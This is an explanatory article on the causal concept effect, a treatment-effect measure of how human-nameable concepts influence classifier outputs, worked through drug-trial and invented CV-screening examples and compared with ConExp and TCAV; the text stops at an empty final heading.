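# The causal concept effect: measuring a concept's influence on a classifier as a treatment effect

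## Classifiers, concepts and treatment effects

The causal concept effect, or CaCE, measures how much a property that people can name, such as the presence of a car in a photograph, influences the output of a trained classifier. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) introduced the measure for image classifiers in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, basing it on treatment effects in statistics. The concept is like the drug in a medical trial, and the classifier's output is like the patient's health. CaCE is the average change in the output when the concept changes and everything else stays the same.

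### What a classifier outputs, and what a concept is

A classifier is a function f that takes an input, such as an image, a restaurant review or a CV, and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The scores are usually probabilities that add up to one. For example, a classifier that predicts the star ratings of reviews might return (0.02, 0.05, 0.13, 0.45, 0.35), which puts 45 per cent on four stars and 35 per cent on five. With two classes, one probability is enough because the other follows from it. The explained model is the classifier whose behaviour someone wants to understand.

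Anyone who can run a classifier can easily get its scores. Explaining them is harder, because a neural network computes them with a very large number of learned parameters, few of which mean anything on their own. One kind of explanation marks the pixels or words in the input that moved the score. Pixels are awkward units for this. As Goyal and colleagues point out, an image has millions of them, each with hundreds of possible values, so there are too many ways of altering an image to survey, while the list of concepts that interest a person is short. It also doesn't help much to learn that a score fell because a patch near the left edge got darker.

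Words are closer to meaning than pixels are, but a single concept can still be spread over many of them. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) uses restaurant reviews and four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. Each can be positive, negative or absent from the review. "The waiter was rude" and "we sat there for an hour before anyone came" share almost no words, but both make the service negative. An explanation that scores single words will split the influence of bad service across dozens of expressions without adding it up.

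A concept is a property of an input that people can name. It may be an object ("the car is present"), a judgement that a text conveys ("the service is praised") or something diffuse, such as the night-time setting that Goyal and colleagues mention. Concepts often occur together, which makes it hard to measure the influence of one alone. In Goyal and colleagues' opening example, cars and bicycles appear together in the training photographs with a correlation of 0.8, and the question is whether the classifier relies on cars to recognise bicycles. Comparing its scores on photographs with and without cars is a poor test, since most of the photographs with cars also contain a bicycle. Ideally, one would remove the car from each photograph, leave the bicycle and run the classifier again. Statisticians have long faced the same difficulty when estimating the effect of a drug on patients.

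### Two outcomes for every patient

Treatment effects are usually defined formally in terms of potential outcomes. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) traces the idea to Neyman's 1923 work on agricultural field trials and credits Rubin with popularising it in the 1970s. In a drug trial, each patient has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the patient's health if they take the drug, and Y(0), their health if they don't. The individual treatment effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). In an example from the textbook section *Problem of causal inference*, a patient called Joyce would live four more years under the standard treatment and one more year after a new operation, so the operation's effect on her is minus three years.

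Nobody can compute that number from observation. If Joyce has the standard treatment, her doctors see the four years and never learn about the one. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) called this the fundamental problem of causal inference: we cannot observe both outcomes on the same unit, meaning whatever receives the treatment. He gave the example of a light switch, where the problem seems to vanish because someone can flick it and look, then flick it back and look again. Holland argued that this works only because of two assumptions, which people rarely state and which do not hold for patients. The room's response must not depend on when the test happens, and the first test must not affect the second.

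The statistical way round the problem gives up on the single patient and asks about the population. The average treatment effect (ATE) is

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

where E stands for the average over all units. Holland's point about the second form is that its two halves can come from different people. Some patients supply information about E[Y(1)], others about E[Y(0)], and no patient has to supply both. If a coin toss decides who takes the drug, the group with the drug and the group without it resemble each other in every respect except by chance, and the plain difference between their average outcomes estimates the ATE.

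An average treatment effect can hide differences between individuals. In an example from the lecture slides *Causal inference* (2014), ten of the twenty members of Zeus's family die if everyone takes the treatment, and ten die if nobody does. The average effect is zero whether the treatment does nothing or saves five relatives and kills five others. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE), written E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], is the average effect among units that share some feature x, such as patients over seventy.

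This notation assumes that "the drug" is a single treatment and that a patient's outcome does not depend on who else takes it. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, mention vaccination as a clear violation of the second assumption, since a person's chance of infection depends on whether their neighbours are vaccinated.

### When the sick take the drug

Outside randomised trials, the reasons people receive a treatment often affect the outcome too, which can distort estimates of the treatment's effect. *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions* (2023) gives the standard example of a medicine that weaker patients are more likely to take. In an invented example, 100 patients are severely ill and 100 are mildly ill. Among the severely ill, 50 per cent recover with the drug and 20 per cent without it. Among the mildly ill, the figures are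 90 and 80 per cent. The drug therefore adds 30 percentage points in the first group and 10 in the second, and since the groups are equally large, the ATE is 20 points.

Now suppose that 80 of the severely ill take the drug and only 20 of the mildly ill do. Of the 100 people on the drug, 58 recover: 40 severe cases and 18 mild ones. Of the 100 people not on it, 68 recover: 4 severe cases and 64 mild ones. The plain difference is minus 10 points, so the drug looks harmful even though it helps both the severely and the mildly ill. This happens because the patients who took the drug were sicker on average from the start. If nobody had taken it, 32 of them would have recovered, compared with 68 of the others.

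Holland called the plain difference the "prima facie" causal effect. It can be computed exactly from enough records, but collecting more records of the same sort does not bring it closer to the ATE.

### Structural causal models and the do-operator

A structural causal model spells out where each quantity comes from. For the drug example, with L for severity, A for taking the drug and Y for recovery, Wang and colleagues' general scheme has three equations:

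L = f_L(ε_L)

A = f_A(L, ε_A)

Y = f_Y(L, A, ε_Y)

The ε terms stand for background causes that the model leaves unexplained. Each equation describes a mechanism, and the equals sign works in one direction only. Severity helps determine who takes the drug, but changing who takes the drug does not change severity. A graph of the same model has arrows from L to A, from L to Y and from A to Y.

An intervention, written do(A = 1), replaces the second equation with A = 1 and leaves the other two unchanged. Everyone then takes the drug, however ill they are, and the ATE is E[Y | do(A = 1)] − E[Y | do(A = 0)]. In the example, E[Y | do(A = 1)] is 70 per cent, while E[Y | A = 1], the average among those who happened to take the drug, is 58 per cent. Greenland and Pearl (2017), in *Causal Diagrams*, trace some of the confusion between the two quantities to the word "control". Experimenters control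 a variable by setting its value, but people who analyse existing records control for a variable only by sorting the records by it.

The background terms also make it possible to ask about the effect in a single case. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for predicting a coin toss, and you guess heads and lose. On average, guessing heads instead of tails has no effect on your winnings. But this coin landed tails, so your guess cost you $10,000. This single-case effect is found by holding the background cause (how the coin fell) fixed and changing only the guess. Theorists call such quantities counterfactual, and they require stronger assumptions than averages do.

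### Confounders, mediators, colliders

In the drug example, severity (L) is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment (A) and the outcome (Y). It creates a second path between them, from A back to L and forward to Y, which adds an association not caused by the drug. This is called a back-door path because it starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment.

A mediator is a variable through which a treatment affects an outcome. If the drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, blood pressure is a mediator, and an analyst who compares only patients with equal blood pressure misses that part of the drug's benefit.

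A collider is a variable with two arrows pointing into it. It blocks the path it lies on, but sorting the data by it creates an association between its causes even if they are independent. In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl gives the example of two independent coin flips and a witness who reports that at least one came up tails. Given that report, if the first coin shows heads, the second must show tails. The same thing can happen in a drug study that analyses only the patients who stayed to the end, if some patients left because of side effects and others because their illness worsened.

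These distinctions decide what to hold fixed. Pearl's back-door criterion accepts a set of variables L if no member of L is an effect of the treatment, directly or at several removes, and if L blocks every back-door path from the treatment to the outcome. When L qualifies, the back-door adjustment formula recovers the result of the intervention from ordinary records:

E[Y | do(A = a)] = Σ_l E[Y | A = a, L = l] · P(L = l)

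*Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) describes adjustment as grouping the data by the confounder, taking the difference between treated and untreated within each group, and averaging the differences over the groups. For the drug this gives 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20 points, the effect that the plain comparison missed. The plain average for the takers, E[Y | A = 1], differs from the adjusted average only in its weights. It uses P(L = l | A = 1), the mix of severe and mild cases among people who took the drug (80 to 20), whereas adjustment uses the mix in the whole population (50 to 50).

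The formula is reliable only if the causal graph behind it is correct. Pearl argues that observational data cannot verify an individual causal assumption, however large the sample. He also warns against adjusting for every available pre-treatment measurement, because adjusting for some of them increases the bias.

### From patients to inputs

For a classifier, the units are inputs, the treatment is a concept and the outcome is the model's score. In the causal graph, circumstances in the world cause concepts, and the concepts and other causes together produce an image or a text (the data-generating process). The classifier turns that input into a score, so concepts can affect the score only through the input.

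Goyal and colleagues stress the difference between the two stages. The process that produces street photographs may be enormously complicated, but the step from photograph to score is known because the analyst has the model. A fixed classifier is very nearly like Holland's light switch. With its random elements switched off, it always gives the same score for the same input, and running it once doesn't affect the next run. The analyst still lacks the photograph that would have existed without the car. With that photograph, the analyst could calculate the individual effect, which can never be observed in medicine, by subtracting one score from the other.

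Changing the unit from a person to a photograph also changes what can count as a treatment. Holland restricted causes to things that could have been otherwise for the unit, so in his view a student's schooling can cause a test score but the student's race or gender cannot. Goyal and colleagues want to measure the effect of the concept "male" on a classifier that detects doctors. This conflicts with Holland's restriction less than it seems to, because one can at least imagine the same photograph with a woman in the same coat and pose.

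### A model that screens CVs

A small invented case will serve from here on. A company uses a model to screen job applications. The model gives each CV a score f between 0 and 1, the probability it assigns to the class "invite to interview", and the score depends on two concepts, each 0 or 1:

f = 0.3 + 0.5S − 0.1D

S = 1 means that the CV lists a senior job title, and D = 1 means that it lists a postgraduate degree. A real classifier would receive the text of the CV, and nobody would have its formula in terms of S and D. The formula is known here so that each method can be checked against the right answer.

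Half of the CVs list a postgraduate degree. Among those that do, 70 per cent also list a senior title, P(S = 1 | D = 1) = 0.7. Among those that do not, 30 per cent do, P(S = 1 | D = 0) = 0.3. That leaves four kinds of CV:

| Postgraduate degree | Senior title | Share of all CVs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| no (D = 0) | no (S = 0) | 35% | 0.3 |
| no (D = 0) | yes (S = 1) | 15% | 0.8 |
| yes (D = 1) | no (S = 0) | 15% | 0.2 |
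| yes (D = 1) | yes (S = 1) | 35% | 0.7 |

We can't tell from the table's four rows how the degree affects the score, because they fit two explanations of why degrees and senior titles go together. The degree may have helped its holders win the senior post, which would make the title a mediator. Or firms may pay for further study by people they have already promoted, which would make the title a confounder.

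## The definition of the causal concept effect

An analyst can apply Goyal and colleagues' definition to the CVs without first deciding whether degrees lead to senior titles or the reverse. Their structural model produces all the concepts in a single step and does not describe how one concept influences another.

### Two equations and an intervention

For an image I, the model is

(C₀, C₁, …, C_k) = h(ε_C)

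I = g(C₀, C₁, …, C_k, ε_I)

C₀ is the concept whose effect the analyst wants to measure, and C₁ to C_k are the other concepts that help cause the image. Each equals 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The function h takes ε_C, which stands for whatever decides which concepts occur together, and returns a list such as "car, no bicycle, night". The function g then makes an image from this list and ε_I, which stands for the details the list leaves open, such as the car's color and position. The two ε terms are independent, so these details carry no information about which concepts are present.

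*CausaLM* (2020) applies the idea to text, using the same pair of equations with a document in place of the image. For the invented CVs, ε_C determines which of the four kinds each CV is, and ε_I determines the applicant's name, the layout and the wording.

To intervene, Goyal and colleagues insert one line between the two equations:

C₀ = a

Here a is 0 or 1. The new line overwrites the value of C₀ that h produced, and the other concepts keep theirs. The causal concept effect is the difference between two averages:

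CaCE(C₀, f) = E_g[f(I) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C₀ = 0)]

The analyst draws many lists of concepts, forces C₀ to be present in all of them, generates images from the lists, runs the classifier f on the images and averages its scores. The analyst then repeats this with C₀ forced to be absent and subtracts the second average from the first. A positive result means that the concept's presence raises the score on average.

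Half of the CVs list a senior title. With the degree forced to be present, the average score is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.45. With the degree forced to be absent, it is 0.55. The CaCE of the degree is therefore −0.10, and the same calculation gives +0.50 for the senior title.

Overwriting one concept makes sense only if it can change while the others stay fixed. Goyal and colleagues note that this fails when concepts exclude each other, as "midday" and "midnight" do. Holding the others fixed also means that, if degrees do help people win senior posts, the figure of −0.10 for the CVs leaves out the part of the degree's effect that comes through the job title.

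### The arrow that the analyst knows

In Goyal and colleagues' causal graph, thin arrows run from the concepts to the image and a thick arrow runs from the image to the classifier's output. The thin arrows follow an idea from earlier work on handwriting, in which a person's intention to write a 7 causes a hand movement that leaves an image of a 7. In the same way, the objects in a scene, the light, the angle and the camera's processing lead to a particular set of pixels.

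The thick arrow represents the classifier f, which the analyst can run on any image, including synthetic ones. As *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) puts it, "the causal system is the predictor itself".

Nobody can write down the thin arrows for street photographs. Goyal and colleagues don't expect back-door adjustment to solve this problem, because analysts can't account for all the confounders of a concept and a natural image. Analysts can't adjust for the image itself either, because the concept affects the pixels. An estimate of the CaCE can therefore be wrong because there are too few images or because they come from the wrong process, but not because the analyst has misjudged the classifier f.

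Some language models return only one sampled answer per call, without probabilities. For such models, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) in *Walk the Talk?* ask each question repeatedly to estimate the distribution of answers, and they pool information across questions because small samples are noisy. The thick arrow then also has sampling error, which more calls to the model reduce.

### What the subscript g stands for

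The subscript in E_g means the averages depend on the process that makes the images. Goyal and colleagues contrast the natural process behind street scenes with a controlled one in which someone pastes a fixed picture of a car onto an existing photograph. Both processes set "the car is present" to 1, but they can have different effects on the same classifier.

Suppose a classifier that scores photographs of bicycles lowers its score by 0.2 whenever a car hides part of the bicycle and otherwise ignores cars. If adding a car on real streets hides part of the bicycle in 30 per cent of scenes, the CaCE of the car is 0.3 × (−0.2) = −0.06. If the analyst instead always pastes the car into an empty corner, it never hides the bicycle and the CaCE is 0. Both figures are correct, but the pasting experiment, though much easier to run, does not show how the classifier will behave on real streets.

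For text, an analyst can now specify g completely by putting a language model inside it. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) does this for three kinds of document, one of which is a personal statement for a job application. The researchers write equations that determine the applicant's concepts, such as education and work experience. GPT-4o then writes the statement from those concepts, a template that fixes the structure, and a persona that supplies motivations and other personal details. The template and the persona serve as ε_I. GPT-4o runs with random sampling switched off, so the same inputs lead to the same text. The researchers can therefore change one concept, recompute any concepts that depend on it, and regenerate the statement with everything else unchanged.

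The effects they compute are exact for this process, but they call their counterfactual texts "silver" rather than gold because GPT-4o writes them by following a template. They object that the counterfactual reviews in CEBaB, the restaurant-review benchmark, come from paid editors who changed existing reviews, and that an edit only approximates what a diner would have written after a different meal. A company that wants to explain how a model treats the CVs it receives has reason to worry about both kinds of counterfactual, since either may differ from what its applicants would have written.

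### The same model with other inputs

The function h also affects the result because it determines the mix of inputs that the averages cover. In the CV model so far the mix makes no difference, since a degree lowers every score by 0.1. Suppose the company replaces the model with one in which the two concepts interact:

f = 0.3 + 0.5S + 0.2D − 0.3SD

A degree now adds 0.2 to the score of a CV without a senior title and takes 0.1 off the score of a CV with one. The average effect depends on how many applicants have senior titles:

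| Applicants | Share with a senior title | CaCE of the degree |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate fair | 10% | +0.17 |
| Usual applicants | 50% | +0.05 |
| Executive search | 90% | −0.07 |

The model is the same in all three rows, and so is the way a degree appears on a CV. *A General Bayesian Nonparametric Approach for Estimating Population-Level and Conditional Causal Effects* (2025) gives the general rule that a population's average effect is the average of the conditional effects, weighted by how common each kind of unit is in that population. Researchers often use the mix in their sample to approximate the mix in the population. For a classifier, the sample is usually a test set, so a CaCE from a test set of graduates' CVs may have the wrong sign for executives.

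Sometimes the relevant inputs are only those that already have the concept. Wang and colleagues describe the corresponding quantity in statistics, the effect of treatment on the treated. Among the usual applicants, 70 per cent of those with a degree have a senior title, so the degree's average effect on their scores is 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.1 = −0.01. Among those without a degree, adding one would raise the score by 0.11 on average. If the company is considering deleting degrees from CVs before the model scores them, it needs the figure of −0.01, because the deletion would change only the CVs that list a degree. Goyal and colleagues similarly suggest measuring the effect on a selected set of images, such as those the classifier gets wrong.

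According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a complete description of an effect names the population, the treatment, the alternative to it, the outcome and any variables that the analysis conditions on. A description of a concept effect must also name the generating process, because that process determines what it means to add the concept. The guidelines use CACE, with a capital A, for an unrelated quantity, the complier average causal effect, which is the average effect among trial participants who comply with their assigned condition.

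### Concepts with more than two values

A colour is not simply present or absent, and food in a restaurant review may be praised, criticised or not mentioned. For such concepts Goyal and colleagues define the effect for a pair of values, a and b:

CaCE(C₀, f, a, b) = E_g[f(I) | do(C₀ = a)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C₀ = b)]

This is the average change in the output when the concept goes from b to a. Swapping a and b changes only the sign. The trouble is that the pairs multiply, and a concept with 13 colours has 78 of them. To get one number for each starting value b, Goyal and colleagues average over the other values:

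CaCE(C₀, f, b) = (1/N) Σ_{n ≠ b} E[f(I) | do(C₀ = n)] − E[f(I) | do(C₀ = b)]

N is the number of values the concept can take. The sum leaves out b, so it has N − 1 terms, but the formula divides it by N. When N = 2, the formula should reduce to the original definition. For the degree in the first CV model, with "no degree" as the starting value, the correct effect is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, but the printed formula gives 0.45/2 − 0.55 = −0.325. It also assigns an effect to a concept that the model ignores. If the score is 0.6 for both values of the concept, the formula gives 0.6/2 − 0.6 = −0.3.

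Perhaps Goyal and colleagues meant the sum to cover the whole difference. In that case an irrelevant concept does get zero, but every other effect is multiplied by (N − 1)/N. This halves the effect of a concept with two values and makes the effect of one with 13 values about 8 per cent too small, which can reverse the ranking of two concepts. A two-valued concept with a true effect of 0.12 would come out at 0.06, behind a 13-valued concept whose true effect of 0.08 would come out at 0.074. Dividing by N − 1 removes the problem on either reading.

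The error may not have affected their experiments. In one check on ten classes of handwritten digits, they treat the digit itself as the concept and state an upper limit of 0.2 for the score, which is the absolute change in probability averaged over the ten classes. A perfect classifier moves a probability of 1 from one class to another, for a total change of 2, or 0.2 per class. Averaging over the nine other digits leaves the limit at 0.2, while dividing by ten instead of nine would have lowered it to 0.18. The evidence is indirect, because 0.2 is also the limit for a single pair of digits. Matton and colleagues define a similar average over the possible values of a concept in a question, and they divide by the number of alternatives.

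### The absolute effect

Averaging over starting values as well brings a new difficulty. The change from bad food to good food raises a predicted rating by exactly as much as the reverse change lowers it, so an average over all changes in both directions is always zero. Abraham and colleagues therefore define an absolute causal concept effect, ACaCE, which takes the size of each pairwise effect before averaging:

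ACaCE(C, f) = (1/M) Σ_{{a, b}} |CaCE(C, f, a, b)|

The sum runs over the M unordered pairs of values. The CaCE for a pair measures the direction and size of the change in the rating when, for example, criticism of the food turns into praise. The ACaCE measures how much the food concept affects the rating overall, regardless of direction.

BERT, an early language model that Abraham and colleagues trained to predict star ratings, provides an example. The first three columns of numbers are the average changes in predicted rating, in stars, that they report. The last column is the ACaCE calculated from those changes.

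| Concept | Negative to positive | Negative to not mentioned | Positive to not mentioned | ACaCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 | 1.00 | −0.82 | 1.24 |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.89 | −0.45 | 0.92 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.79 | −0.50 | 0.85 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.44 | −0.23 | 0.47 |

The table also has a small inconsistency. By the definition, for one fixed population, the effect of going from negative to positive must equal the effect of going from negative to not mentioned plus the effect of going from not mentioned to positive. For food, the two steps add up to 1.00 + 0.82 = 1.82 stars, but the direct change is 1.90. This is probably because each figure averages over only the reviews that have an edited partner for that change, so the three columns describe slightly different populations.

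Opposite effects can still cancel in the ACaCE, because it averages over inputs before taking absolute values. If two thirds of applicants had senior titles, the CaCE of the degree in the second CV model would be 1/3 × 0.2 − 2/3 × 0.1 = 0, and so would the ACaCE, even though the degree changes every score. These changes show up only in the effects on individual inputs, which Abraham and colleagues use for their main comparisons.

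### Probabilities, log-odds and distances

So far, the output f(I) has been a single number. When the classifier scores several classes, Toker and colleagues define the CaCE as a vector with one entry per class. The entries always add up to zero, because one class can gain probability only if others lose it, so anyone who wants a single number has to combine them in some way other than adding them.

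*CausaLM* contains an example with three classes in which the probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for the original text and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) for the counterfactual one. Different researchers' methods would summarise this change as follows:

| Summary of the change | Used by | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the absolute changes | *CausaLM* | 0.6 |
| Mean absolute change per class | Goyal and colleagues, for ten classes | 0.2 |
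| Change in the most probable class | Abraham and colleagues, for star ratings | 0 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Matton and colleagues | 0.32 |

The change in the most probable class is 0 because the first class remains the most probable, although its probability falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The maximum possible mean absolute change falls as the number of classes rises. It is 1 for two classes and 0.2 for ten, so an effect of 0.15 is small with two classes and close to the maximum with ten. Matton and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/p(y)), summed over the possible answers y, to measure how far the counterfactual distribution q is from the original distribution p. It is not symmetric, and exchanging p and q lowers the value from 0.32 to 0.24. They point out that other distances would also fit their definition. Of the four summaries, only the change in the most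 probable class has a sign, because star ratings have an order.

The choice can also reverse a ranking of concepts, even with only two classes. Suppose that half of the CVs are borderline and get a score of 0.50, while the other half are nearly hopeless and get 0.01. Listing a professional licence raises a borderline CV to 0.60 and does nothing for a hopeless one. Mentioning a referral from an employee raises a hopeless CV to 0.05 and does nothing for a borderline one. The table compares their average effects in probability, in log-odds (the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is the scale on which many classifiers compute their scores internally, also called the logit) and in Kullback–Leibler divergence:

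| Output scale | Licence | Referral |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Log-odds | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.010 | 0.021 |

Measured in probability, the licence has two and a half times the effect of the referral. Measured in log-odds, the referral has four times the effect of the licence, because the referral's step from 0.01 to 0.05 multiplies the odds by more than five, while the licence's step from 0.50 to 0.60 multiplies them by only 1.5.

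The choice of scale matters when explanations are judged by how they rank concepts. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, call an explanation method order-faithful if it ranks one concept change above another exactly when the first has the larger CaCE. An explanation that ranks the licence first is order-faithful in probabilities but not in log-odds. Published work sometimes mixes scales. Abraham and colleagues describe the model's output as a vector of probabilities, refer to differences between logits when introducing their simplest baseline, and report the average effects in stars.

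The right scale depends on how the scores are used. If the company picks applicants by lottery, with each score as the chance of an interview, probabilities are the right scale, and the licence leads to five extra interviews per hundred applicants while the referral leads to two. If it invites everyone who scores above 0.55, the licence leads to extra interviews for half of all applicants and the referral leads to none. Log-odds suit a researcher who wants to find out what the model has learned about referrals, including from CVs that the company would never have considered.

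## Why correlation-based scores mislead

Computing a CaCE requires pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept. Most analysts instead have a trained model and a collection of inputs labeled for whether the concept is present, which is enough to compute two other scores, ConExp and TCAV. ConExp is the model's average output on inputs with the concept minus its average output on inputs without it. TCAV uses a direction in the network's internal activations that separates the two groups, and measures whether moving in that direction raises the output. Both scores can be high even when the concept has no effect on the model's output.

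### The plain difference on the CVs

Goyal and colleagues use ConExp as their baseline without any intervention. Its formula is that of the CaCE with the do-operators removed:

ConExp(C, f) = E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0]

Suppose age explains why degrees and senior titles go together in the invented CVs. Half the applicants are over 40, and of these, 75 per cent list a degree and 90 per cent a senior title. Among the younger half, the figures are 25 and 10 per cent. Within each age group, degrees and titles are independent, and neither helps anyone get the other. These numbers reproduce the four shares in the original table.

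CVs with a degree then score 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.55 on average, and CVs without one score 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. ConExp is +0.10, while the CaCE is −0.10. The signs differ because of age, even though age is not in the model's formula. Degree holders tend to be older, older applicants tend to have senior titles, and the model adds more for a senior title than it subtracts for a degree.

The gap has a general form. Let Z stand for the other concepts, m₁(z) for the average score of inputs that have the concept and for which Z = z, and m₀(z) for the average score of those that lack it. Then

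ConExp = Σ_z m₁(z) P(z | C = 1) − Σ_z m₀(z) P(z | C = 0)

Adding and subtracting Σ_z m₀(z) P(z | C = 1) splits this into two parts:

ConExp = Σ_z [m₁(z) − m₀(z)] P(z | C = 1) + Σ_z m₀(z) [P(z | C = 1) − P(z | C = 0)]

If Z includes all the confounders, the part before the plus sign is the concept's average effect on inputs that already have it. The part after the plus sign is the baseline difference, the gap that would remain between the two groups if no input had the concept. For the degree, the effect is −0.10 and the baseline difference is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = +0.20, which add up to +0.10.

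In the second CV model, where degree and title interact, the CaCE is 0.05 but ConExp is −0.01 + 0.20 = 0.19, where the 0.20 is the baseline difference. ConExp can also err in the other direction. If 30 per cent of degree holders and 70 per cent of those without degrees had senior titles, ConExp in the first model would be −0.10 − 0.20 = −0.30, three times the true penalty.

The +0.10 correctly describes the model's scores, since people with degrees do get higher ones. But an applicant deciding whether to leave a degree off their CV needs the causal effect, which is −0.10.

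### How TCAV finds a direction for a concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The method needs access to the network's internal activations, the list of numbers each layer produces as the network processes an input. The analyst picks a layer, and a(x) denotes that layer's activations for input x.

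To define a concept, the analyst collects examples of it, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random photographs for contrast. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier separates them with a flat boundary in the space of activations. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the concept's side.

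Next, the analyst measures how the network responds to a small step along v. Let h_k be the function that leads from the layer to the logit for class k, such as "zebra". For each input x, the directional derivative is

S(x) = ∇h_k(a(x)) · v

S(x) is the rate at which the zebra logit changes as the activations of x move towards "striped". The TCAV score is the share of inputs of class k for which S(x) is positive. A score of 0.9 means that a small step towards "striped" raises the logit for 90 per cent of the zebra photographs.

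Any set of pictures yields some vector, even if the pictures have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the linear classifier many times, typically 500, with a new random set each time, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ from 0.5 in a two-sided t-test. In one layer of an image network, for example, the test removed a high score of "dotted" for zebras. The test guards against directions that change from run to run, but not against confounders, because the concept examples stay the same. If every picture of a car also shows a road, all 500 directions will partly reflect roads.

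In the CV example, this can reverse the conclusion. The screening model has a layer with two units, one holding S, the senior title, and the other holding D, the degree, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The model's score is 0.3 + 0.5a₁ − 0.1a₂, so its gradient is (0.5, −0.1) for every CV. A linear classifier trained to separate CVs with a degree from those without one uses both units, because the degree unit is noisy and a senior title makes a degree more likely. Least squares gives a direction proportional to (0.48, 1). The derivative along it is 0.5 × 0.48 − 0.1 = +0.14 for every CV, so the TCAV score of the degree is 1.0, although a degree always lowers the model's score.

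With noise of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the direction is about (0.08, 1), the derivative is −0.06 and the TCAV score is 0, which correctly indicates a negative effect. The average effect of the degree is −0.10 in both cases, and the only change is how precisely the layer records degrees.

### Four datasets with a reference effect

Goyal and colleagues compared both scores with a reference effect on four datasets. In the simplest dataset, each image shows one red or green bar, the classes are "horizontal" and "vertical", and the concept is the bar's colour. Because a program draws the images, the researchers could recolour the bar in each test image, run the classifier again and compute the true effect.

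They varied how often red appears in each class and trained a small network on each version. They report no ConExp for the 90/10 row below, which comes from a separate run with enough training data for the network to ignore colour. The fifth column shows the ConExp of a perfect classifier that ignores colour, assuming equally large classes and the same mix of colours in the test set as in training.

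| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect | ConExp | ConExp of a perfect classifier that ignores colour | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.00 | – | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The measured ConExp stays within 0.05 of the value in the fifth column, whether colour has no effect or an effect of 0.58. It reflects the mix of colours in the data and hardly anything about the network. Red vertical bars and green horizontal ones would show whether the network follows colour or orientation, but they make up only one image in a hundred in the 99/1 data.

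The second dataset uses photographs of bathrooms and showers. The researchers pasted a cut-out object, such as a dog, into some of them, always at the same size and place. They chose these two scenes because classifiers confuse them. With scenes that are easier to tell apart, the object didn't change the networks' predictions, so the true effect was zero.

For CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the classifier sorts faces into male and female, and the concept is blonde hair. The reference here is only approximate because it comes from StarGAN, a generative network that redraws a face with another hair colour. If StarGAN changes anything else in the face, the reference includes the effect of that change too.

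| Dataset | Share with the concept in each class | Reference effect | ConExp | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom / shower | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| | 95% / 5% | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Women / men | 60% / 40% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| | 99% / 50% | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| | 98% / 2% | 0.45 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| | 95% / 5% | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
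| | 99% / 1% | 0.52 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The fourth dataset, Colored-MNIST, contains coloured handwritten digits. Each digit has a typical colour, and a parameter σ sets how far individual images vary from it, so when σ is small, colour almost identifies the digit. The effect is the mean absolute change per class. At σ = 0.02, the true effect is 0.094, ConExp is 0.154 and TCAV is 0.160. At σ = 0.05, the three figures are 0.058, 0.118 and 0.117. ConExp exceeds the true effect by 0.06 to 0.07 at all seven values of σ tested, so proportionally it exaggerates weak effects the most. It is twice the true effect at σ = 0.05 and 1.6 times the true effect at σ = 0.02.

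ConExp is too high in all 20 comparisons across the four datasets, partly because each dataset ties the concept to a class. A network that learns this tie will respond to the concept in the same direction as the correlation in the data, so the effect and the baseline difference will have the same sign. None of the 20 cases has opposite signs, as the CVs do.

Within each dataset, ConExp also ranks the biased versions in the same order as the reference does, except for two neighbouring rows for blonde hair. A stronger correlation in the data usually produces a network that relies more on the concept, so a measure of the correlation is a fair guess at that reliance. The guess is wrong when a network relies on the concept less than the correlation suggests, as in the 90/10 run.

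### A high score at zero effect

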